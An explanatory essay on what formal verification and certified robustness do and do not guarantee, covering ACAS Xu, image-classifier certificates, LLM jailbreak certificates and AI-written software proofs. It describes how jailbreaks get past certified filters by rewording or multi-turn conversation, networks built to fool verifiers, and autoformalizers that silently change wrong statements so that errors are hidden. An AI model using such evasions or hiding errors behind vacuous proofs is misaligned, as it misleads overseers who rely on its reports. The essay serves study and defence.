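Bak and Tran made every assumption in the system's favour. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would face much harder conditions, so a failure under these ones is strong evidence against the system's safety.

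The attempted proof failed almost immediately. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a path to a collision, and the first ones also led to collisions in the original system. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The ownship starts to turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to get clear |
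| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The ownship is already moving clear, and the advisories turn it back into the intruder's path |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 | Right turns continue to the end, when stopping earlier would probably have avoided the collision |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 | A long left turn changes to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

The tail chase is the most worrying because the system causes the collision. For seven seconds the networks output "clear of conflict". From then on every advisory is a right turn, and the ownship swings through almost 90 degrees into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it. In the slow-intruder case, the change of direction comes just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where the angle θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but the network's input changes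 by 360 degrees, and Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

None of these four flights ever enters the input region of any of the ten properties from 2017. For example, φ₃ applies only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or faster, and the fastest of the four flew at 964. This is a relevance gap in the strict sense, because the four collisions would have happened in the same way even if all ten properties had held for every network.

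Random simulation would have found some of these problems, but not all. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in the simulated same-altitude collisions, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

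These figures come from encounters spread evenly over all speeds and angles, so they don't show how often a real aircraft would be in danger. The counterexamples also don't contradict the earlier simulations, which measured the overall rate of near collisions, because a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few. The tail chase refutes a claim that the system never steers an aircraft into a collision, but if a safety case claims that the system makes collisions rarer, the tail chase is a reason to check the numbers more closely. Bak and Tran tested an early prototype, and only its networks, so the fault could lie in the original table's policy or in its compression.

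Bak and Tran did prove that, for a narrower range with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system has no path to a near collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies to the system with rounding, so anyone relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks for collisions only once a second. At these speeds, two aircraft meeting head-on can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The counterexamples are valid without this extension because their collisions occur at the times checked.

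### Single-decision properties derived from the hazard

A property of one decision can be enough if someone has derived it from the hazard. Suppose there is a set of states, Safe, such that

Safe(s) ⟹ s is not a near collision
Safe(s) and a = N(s) ⟹ Safe(f(s, a))

If an encounter begins in Safe, the second line implies that it stays there from each second to the next until it ends. Like φ₃, the second line concerns a single advisory, but it includes f.

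Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, applied this idea to a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They call an advisory "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, a stronger or opposite advisory could still prevent a collision. They then used Reluplex to search for situations where a network issues an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. It found 3,957 counterexamples in 42,032 queries. Some may be false alarms, because the researchers had to enlarge the unsafe regions slightly to give them straight edges. Reluplex had proved most of the 2017 properties, but it found thousands of possible failures when the property was derived from the hazard, although the networks were different.

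Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) present a more general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions already proved safe for unlimited time under the laws of motion. From the envelope they derive a property of the network, and if the network satisfies it, the safety proof also applies to the network. They tested eight networks for vertical advisories, with the intruder in level flight, and found two safe and six unsafe. In one counterexample, a network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

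The two positive results exclude clear-of-conflict advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for those two networks as well. "Proved safe for unlimited time" is therefore correct only for using active advisories to avoid an intruder in level flight.

Other researchers work forwards. Julian and Kochenderfer began with every state at the edge of sensor range and calculated all the states that could follow. They proved that a simplified horizontal system avoids near collisions when the ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. The network analysis alone took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran later checked the full-size networks at the same two speeds, with rounding, in about a minute. The forward method can also include slow pilots and faulty sensors. In the vertical system, a three-second pilot delay made near collisions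 reachable, because the networks kept reversing their advice. A rule against repeated reversals restored the proof. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analyses ACAS Xu over a fixed period, so its results do not cover what happens afterwards.

Research on closed-loop proofs continues, partly because they are still much harder to scale than proofs about a network alone. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tries to apply the fast tools for single networks to systems where the network and the physical process affect each other. It uses branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into smaller parts and discards those it can settle.

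### From sanity checks to safety properties

In their 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues used the ten properties mainly to test their solver. They wrote that it would be interesting to verify next that following the advisories really does avoid collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer, two of the paper's co-authors, later described the properties as "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. But the 2017 paper also says that proving no inputs can produce an erroneous alert is paramount for certification, and a reader could easily take the ten properties as the start of such a proof.

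Many later researchers have used these properties and networks as a standard test, and some describe them in stronger terms. *UR4NNV* (2024) refers to "ten safety properties" of a highly safety-critical system, and *MUC-G4* (2025) describes the networks as a benchmark for testing the safety of flight control. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) more cautiously takes the 2017 proofs only as a sign that the technique could work on real networks. A yearly contest for solvers still includes all ten properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days.

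The meaning of a property can also change when another paper reuses it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses φ₂ and counts an output as unsafe when clear of conflict has the lowest score. In the 2017 networks, the lowest score marks the best advice, and φ₂ is violated only when clear of conflict has the highest score. Clear of conflict is normally the right advice for a slow intruder more than ten miles away, so the 2026 version labels the right advice unsafe. The mistake hardly matters for comparing solvers, which can be timed on any set of outputs. In a safety case, however, a proof that "unsafe" outputs are rare would mean that the networks rarely give the right advice in this situation.

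## Certified robustness: guarantees for small input changes and the attacks that occur

Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because that system's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. Researchers therefore prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, which requires no such formula. The hazard is that someone tampers with an input and the system responds harmfully, such as a car driving past a stop sign or a chatbot helping with a crime.

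### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof about a single input x. It gives a radius r such that, for a classifier F,

‖δ‖ < r ⟹ F(x + δ) = F(x)

where δ is any change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size. Researchers measure size in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

The certificate covers every attack inside the radius, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample within the radius would refute the certificate, whereas a robustness score from testing allows for some failures.

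Developers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that this figure varies widely between training runs that differ only in random seed, and that a network that scores above average on one test set may not do so on another.

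### Deriving a radius from noise

Exact methods, such as the solver for the ACAS Xu networks, don't scale to large image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by treating the network as a black box. They make many copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and run the network on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

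Suppose that label A comes up with probability at least pA, and no other label with probability above pB. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse. The radius follows in five steps:

1. An attacker changes the image by δ. The noisy copies of the changed image are distributed like those of the original, but shifted by δ.
2. Nothing is known about the network except pA and pB, so assume the worst network that fits them. It answers A only on the side away from the shift, so that the shift carries as many copies as possible out of A's region. A standard result on hypothesis tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that the boundary of this worst region is a flat plane at right angles to δ.
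3. In the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For A's region to hold a share pA of the original copies, the plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image in that direction. The shift moves the centre of the copies ‖δ‖ towards the plane, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. By the same reasoning, the share of any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).
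5. A still wins if Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Rearranged, this means that ‖δ‖ is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. They estimated pA from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so a given certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy was 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3.

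### The radius in pixels

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, every value can move by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017. Screens usually divide the range into 255 steps of brightness, and 0.0017 is about 0.42 of one step. Some other changes to the same image are much larger by this measure:

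| Change to the image | ℓ₂ size | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten everything by 1 step of 255 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Brighten everything by 10 steps | 15 | 24 |
| Put a black sticker on a white surface, covering 1 per cent of the image | 39 | 61 |

The certificate gives no reason to expect a classifier to withstand changes outside the radius, although most classifiers will cope with some of them, such as a slight brightening of a photograph. Rotations and shifts also tend to fall outside the radius. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but is a large change in any such norm for most images.

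### What attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues asked who would need to attack a system with a change too small to see. They found that well over fifty papers on defences followed the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only within a small radius. They looked for a real product or service where attackers would face that restriction and found no compelling example.

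Real attackers aren't limited to small input changes. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put stickers on it, cover it or knock it over. Cars also have to handle signs that the wind has blown down.

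A certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers none of these attacks on the sign. If the hazard is that a car drives through a junction because somebody has tampered with the sign, the certificate should barely change a reviewer's estimate of the risk. Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, and they reason about what attackers would sensibly do but do not count actual attacks. They also accept that an attacker may prefer a less visible change when one is available, but an attacker who cannot succeed inside the radius can still make a change outside it.

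### Certified answers that are wrong

Enlarging the radius to fix this creates a different problem, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. If the radius is large enough, the right answer can change inside it while the classifier's answer is guaranteed to stay the same.

They tested a published classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its certified accuracy was 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within that limit so that they would look like different digits, and asked 40 people to label the results:

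| | 100 automated examples | 50 examples made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| Classifier agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

On the automated examples, the classifier kept the original label 96 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but the unstated premise that a change of 0.4 never turns one digit into another was false. Only the linking claim needs that premise, so this is a relevance gap. It is an unusually bad one because the verified property itself requires the classifier to give the wrong answer.

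Certificates for photographs have far smaller radii, so they don't yet have this problem. But the same paper includes a photograph of a goldfinch edited to show a pineapple instead, and the ℓ₂ size of the edit is only 19. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 image by 13 steps out of 255 is a slightly larger change, so a radius that covered this brightening would cover the pineapple too. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places images with the same right answer closer together than images with different answers would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

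Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. They searched beyond the nearest image with a wrong label for one surrounded by other images with that same label. They allowed the changes to be large in the ℓ₂ norm but kept them smooth and natural-looking. Against randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attack images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for untouched images.

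Ghiasi and colleagues write that the average radius was larger for attack images than for untouched ones in every setting, but their figures show the opposite on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels (for example, 0.38 against 0.61 at σ = 0.5). This matters little to anyone relying on the certificates, because a radius of 0.38 around a wrong label is still a valid certificate. In a second experiment they attacked networks certified by a different method, which calculates layer by layer an upper limit on how much a small input change could affect the output. At the larger of two radii, the smaller networks certified a wrong label for about 33 per cent of attack images and the right label for about 28 per cent of untouched images.

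### The dispute over security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) generalized this observation in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different label. It exists for attacked images as well as clean ones, so it can't show whether someone has already tampered with the image. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified on all of them. The paper also warns that attackers who can see the certificates learn where to search, and that users may drop other precautions when they see the word "guarantee".

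The argument is strongest for a system in use, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. It is weaker against certified accuracy on a test set, because developers have the right answers and count only correct predictions. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they expect the false confidence to outweigh it. They don't measure this, so it remains a judgement about how people read certificates.

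The best defence of the field is in an earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which argues that resisting small changes is a minimal requirement for any system in a security-critical role, and that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. Both points are reasonable. A classifier that fails on invisible changes probably shouldn't steer a car, but meeting a minimal requirement isn't enough to justify accepting a system, which is what a safety case must do. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also from within the field, states that high certified accuracy does not generally carry over to other kinds of change, or to inputs very unlike the test data.

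Other researchers have responded by certifying robustness to changes that attackers do make. A patch certificate, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines it, covers any content inside any one of a chosen set of regions. Many of these methods mask parts of the image in turn and compare the classifier's predictions. If the masks are large enough, at least one covers the whole patch, so the attacker can't influence the prediction made under that mask. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend a version that raises an alarm so that it also covers images the classifier mislabels. *MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already carry a patch when they reach a deployed system.

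A patch certificate is much more relevant to stickers than a small-change certificate. It still covers only part of the hazard, because a fallen sign is not a patch. The developer also has to choose the patch size beforehand, and *CertMask* (2025) leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

Rotation, scaling and shifting follow simple formulas, and *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists earlier methods that certify robustness to them. Weather has no such formula, so some researchers represent the change with an image generator, and the 2026 paper uses text descriptions. A proof about generated fog then needs the further claim that real fog affects the classifier in the same way.

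### Certificates for language models

The usual worry for a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker doesn't need to hide the change to the prompt from a human reader, so researchers measure its size by the number of characters or tokens (words and pieces of words) changed rather than by whether a person would notice it.

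Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced the first certificate of this kind, called erase-and-check. It was a response to an attack from the same year in which a string of about 20 meaningless tokens, added to a harmful request, often made models comply. The method uses a safety filter, a second model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It erases tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs the filter on every version. Suppose R is a harmful request and an attacker adds three tokens:

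```
R  a  b  c     filter: safe
R  a  b        filter: safe
R  a           filter: safe
R              filter: harmful  ->  reject the whole prompt
```

If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is R itself. So if the filter flags R alone, the method rejects R with any added ending of up to d tokens. The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's ordinary accuracy on undisguised requests. This was 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100 per cent with a smaller model the researchers trained on other requests from the same collection.

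Similar versions cover tokens inserted in the middle of a request. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, the computation required rises steeply, since there are more than a billion ways to erase six tokens from a 100-token prompt.

Many harmful requests fall outside the guarantee:

- requests that the filter misses even in their plain form
- requests that the attacker rewords, translates or presents as fiction
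- requests that the attacker splits across several messages
- requests with more than d added tokens

This coverage is partial, but it is more useful than the stop sign certificate because Kumar and colleagues designed the property around an attack people were using.

A rival method, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out in full, gives the probability that the defence holds. If each of N altered copies fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence holds when at least half of them fail:

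P(defence holds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With 10 copies and α = 0.8, this is about 0.994. But the proof calculates α by assuming that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The proof depends on this premise, so the fault is a false assumption. The 2025 paper assumes only that the attack fails with at least a stated probability, and derives a new bound from this weaker assumption.

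Later certificates are more refined but still count edits. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculate them by solving knapsack problems, a standard type of puzzle about filling a limited space. They also attacked existing defences that involve no randomness and found that most of those they tested had almost no resistance. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, call their method "Certified Semantic Smoothing", but its guarantee holds only if the attacker changes no more than a set number of tokens in the part of the prompt open to change. An attacker can easily exceed that limit by rewriting every sentence while keeping the meaning.

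All of these guarantees concern a single prompt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) covers whole conversations. If each message has a guaranteed probability of at least 0.95 of leaving the conversation safe, multiplying these probabilities gives a guarantee of only about 0.60 after ten messages and 0.08 after fifty. The paper obtains a stronger guarantee by grouping similar states of a conversation and bounding the risk within and between groups. In one example with 20 messages, the guaranteed probability that the conversation stays safe rises from 0.12 to 0.24.

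In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker could change up to five characters in each message. The paper also cites conversational attacks that lead a model step by step towards harmful content, with near-perfect success against commercial models in fewer than ten messages. Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee does not cover these attacks, which rely on what the messages mean. They also tried an attack of this type and found that six models stayed safe more often than the bound required, which they take as confirmation that the bound holds in practice. The result is useful as a test of those models, but it can neither confirm nor refute a guarantee about five-character edits.

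The erase-and-check theorem from 2023 still holds in 2026, but it becomes less relevant to jailbreaks as a whole as more attackers switch from adding strings of tokens to using conversation.

### Proofs over real numbers, computers with rounding

Most proofs about neural networks treat their values as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of operations can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format,

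(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. A network adds up thousands of terms, and different chips and software add them in different orders.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs on which two verification programs were wrong. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested could be misled in this way. Because they designed these networks to mislead verifiers, the result matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the network's supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding is more likely to matter when two labels have almost equal scores.

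A speaker at an event of the research organisation FAR.AI said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant". "Unreliable" would be a better word, because the proof that no small change alters the answer assumes exact arithmetic. If the deployed computer rounds, that assumption is false, so the answer may change inside the certified radius and the verified property may be false of the real system. The sticker on the stop sign is a case of irrelevance, because the property stays true and the car still fails to stop.

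Rounding errors and the sticker attack also need different remedies. A verifier can include rounding in its calculation, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that covering every order of operations a deployed system might use is much harder computationally. Even a certificate that covered every order would not cover the sticker attack.

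## AI-written software proofs: what "proved not to crash" covers

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that actually runs. One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor carries out. Such proofs are extremely long, and few projects could spare the years of expert work they used to take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

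Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, describes Claude as verifying 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) is narrower and more accurate. The theorems establish that the code doesn't crash when called through 239 particular entry points in those libraries. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers or leak its users' data.

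### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test runs software on a stream of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, the source of the 123 libraries, does this for open-source code. Each test has an entry point, a short function that passes a string of bytes to some part of the library. For an image library it could look like this:

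```
test(bytes):
    picture = decode(bytes)
    discard picture
    exit normally
```

The test fails only if the program crashes, uses memory it shouldn't, or violates an assertion, so nobody has to specify the right picture. An assertion is a check that programmers have written into the code, for example that a picture's width is greater than zero.

A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement about all of them:

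for every input d smaller than 64 MB, Run(P, d) exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

P is the test and its library, compiled into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Run is a mathematical model of a computer executing that program. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a language for formal proofs, and Rocq's kernel, which checks each step, accepted them. EconoTimes reports that all this took a few weeks.

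An attempted proof can also expose a bug. Suppose a message contains some text and a number n meant to give the text's length, and the program copies n bytes. To show that the program never reads past the end of the text, Claude has to show that n never exceeds the text's actual length. If the program doesn't check n, no proof exists, and any message with a larger n is a counterexample. A fuzzer that guesses blindly can miss a bug of this sort for a long time. If the bug appears only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, random guesses trigger it about once in 4.3 billion tries.

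According to Anthropic, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it patched bugs it found along the way. A proof about a patched library gives no assurance to someone who still runs the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications Claude failed to prove, and has invited others to check the work.

### The trusted base and the modelled computer

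Nobody will or needs to read 180 million lines of proof, because a small proof checker verifies them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model's tendency to make things up is harmless here, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Readers still have to trust the checker, the model of the processor, the model of how Linux runs a program, and the statement of the theorem. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) approves of working on compiled code because the proof then doesn't depend on a correct compiler or a separate mathematical account of each programming language. Keles still calls the remaining trusted base huge. Keles also says that when people discuss new proofs in Lean, another proof language, they now worry that an AI may have exploited a flaw in the checker.

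The theorem is also limited to its model of the computer, a RISC-V machine with a fixed amount of memory, running a program that does one thing at a time and contains all the library code it uses. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. They also use glibc, a standard C library loaded at run time, whereas the verified programs contain a smaller one called musl.

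The program on a typical laptop is a different sequence of instructions from the one in the theorem. A mistake in the image library's own source code would usually show up in both, so the proof is good evidence about the laptop version. But a mistake in glibc, or one that the compiler introduces only on x86, could crash the laptop version even though the theorem is true. The proof doesn't support the linking claim that the two versions behave alike.

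Leip's own project, a collaboration between the security companies Zellic and V12, shows how much work it takes to close this gap. Before reaching its main function, a simple x86 program using glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as a RISC-V program using musl. The musl routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions, while the glibc version that the project had to analyse takes 316.

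The team proved a security property of a complete x86 program with glibc built in. The theorem assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up. If every run crashed then, the part of the theorem about how the program finishes would be vacuously true, although other parts would still limit what the program could do before the crash.

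### Faults that never crash a program

Suppose the program that copies n bytes sends the copied text back to the customer who wrote the message. Without a check on n, a customer can ask for more text than they sent and receive whatever lies next in memory. A no-crash proof rules this out, because the program would be reading memory it shouldn't.

Suppose a programmer adds the check, but the program always sends back its entire 1,000-byte reply area, which still contains part of the previous customer's message. The program reads only memory it is allowed to read and exits normally, so the theorem holds even though one customer sees another's data.

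| Fault | Does the no-crash theorem exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A malformed file makes the decoder write outside its own memory | Yes, on the modelled computer |
| The decoder returns the wrong picture | Only if an assertion would catch it |
| The program sends one user's data to another from its own memory | Only if an assertion would catch it |
| A login check accepts an expired password | Only if an assertion would catch it |
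| A 100 MB file crashes the decoder | No |
| A function that none of the tests call crashes | No |

The value of the proof therefore depends on the hazard. Attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer, so the proof should considerably lower a reviewer's estimate of the risk of a takeover through a malformed file. But the proof has a relevance gap if the hazard is that a hospital's software displays the wrong scan, because a decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the theorem.

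Assertions can narrow the gap. A test for a compression library could assert that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. *log who watches the watchers* quotes a theorem of this kind, proved in Lean for data under 1 GB. This is a much stronger property than not crashing, but it applies only to files that the library's own compressor produced, so protecting someone who opens a hostile file from the internet requires a different theorem.

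Crashes are wrong in almost any program, so the same property can be used for 123 libraries without anyone describing what each library is for. Wrong results have no common sign like this. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. The "oracle" in the title is a way to tell that a run has gone wrong. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

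The study tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. It looked for both known past bugs and new ones. This kind of search complements the October proofs, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out bugs.

### Signal: properties taken from the purpose of the software

Google DeepMind chose a more demanding property for a single piece of software. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified code from libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. Their AI agents proved that the protocol's initial handshake, and the procedure that keeps changing the keys during a conversation, provide:

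- **handshake secrecy:** an attacker cannot learn the key that the two users agree on
- **authentication:** each user is really communicating with the other
- **forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages
- **post-compromise security:** after such a theft, later messages become private again once the users' devices have exchanged fresh keys

These properties come from what Signal is for. They are far more relevant than a proof that the app doesn't crash if the hazard is a stranger reading someone's messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues also connect them to the machine code, and describe their proofs as the first to do this for the unmodified code of a widely used protocol implementation. The 2005 proof for Wi-Fi left out the step where a device installs its key. Such a step is harder to overlook in a proof about machine code, because the prover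 has to reason about its instructions.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | One program built around libsignal |
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Secrecy and authentication of messages |
| Origin of the property | Existing fuzz tests | Specifications that an AI agent wrote with human guidance |
| Modelled processor | RISC-V | AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design |
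| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean |

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, though the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives the figure as over three million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted part in six or seven working weeks, but reading the proofs would take more than 30 years.

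A stranger could still read the messages in other ways. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program handles one-to-one sessions and messages but does not include all of libsignal. The proofs also can't help a user whose phone has spyware or who sends a message to the wrong person. These are limits of coverage rather than relevance, since the verified properties do block a major route to the hazard.

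### True theorems that establish nothing

In both projects the prover could not choose an easier theorem, because the fuzz tests already existed and DeepMind's system accepted a proof only if it matched an approved specification. An AI that writes both the theorem and the proof may prove something true but useless.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 test by Cornish and colleagues of autoformalizers, which are AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. The input was a deliberately wrong piece of algebra: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is

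3ˣ⁺² = 3ˣ × 3² = 5 × 9 = 45

A faithful translation would be impossible to prove. An autoformalizer named Kimina produced this instead:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ means that x must be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), a restriction that was not in the original. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3ˣ is never 5. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and here the "if" part is always false. Lean will therefore accept a proof of the theorem, and would also accept one with 52 or 1,000 in place of 51. If x could be any real number, x would be about 1.465 and the theorem would be false.

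The theorem states a vacuous property, and its proof is correct. Cornish and colleagues found that every autoformalizer they tested that had extra training for the task silently changed wrong statements in this way, and that those best at translating correct statements did it most. Ranking such systems by their results on correct mathematics would therefore favour the ones that most often hide an error.

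A theorem can also be useless without being vacuous. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Tolmach and Klaus cite two other studies from 2026 that measure how often AI-written specifications are wrong. In one, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its statements, 89.5 per cent compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that compiled were unfaithful.

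The other study examined specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. The specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. For a program that returns the position of the largest number in a list, these faults might be:

- The specification forgets to require that the list contain at least one number.
- It requires only that the position lie within the list, so a program that always returns the first position passes.
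- It requires the first position where the largest number occurs, although any such position would do.

The second fault is the dangerous one for a safety case because it lets an incorrect program have a valid proof. The other two tend to make proofs of correct programs fail, so someone is likely to notice them.

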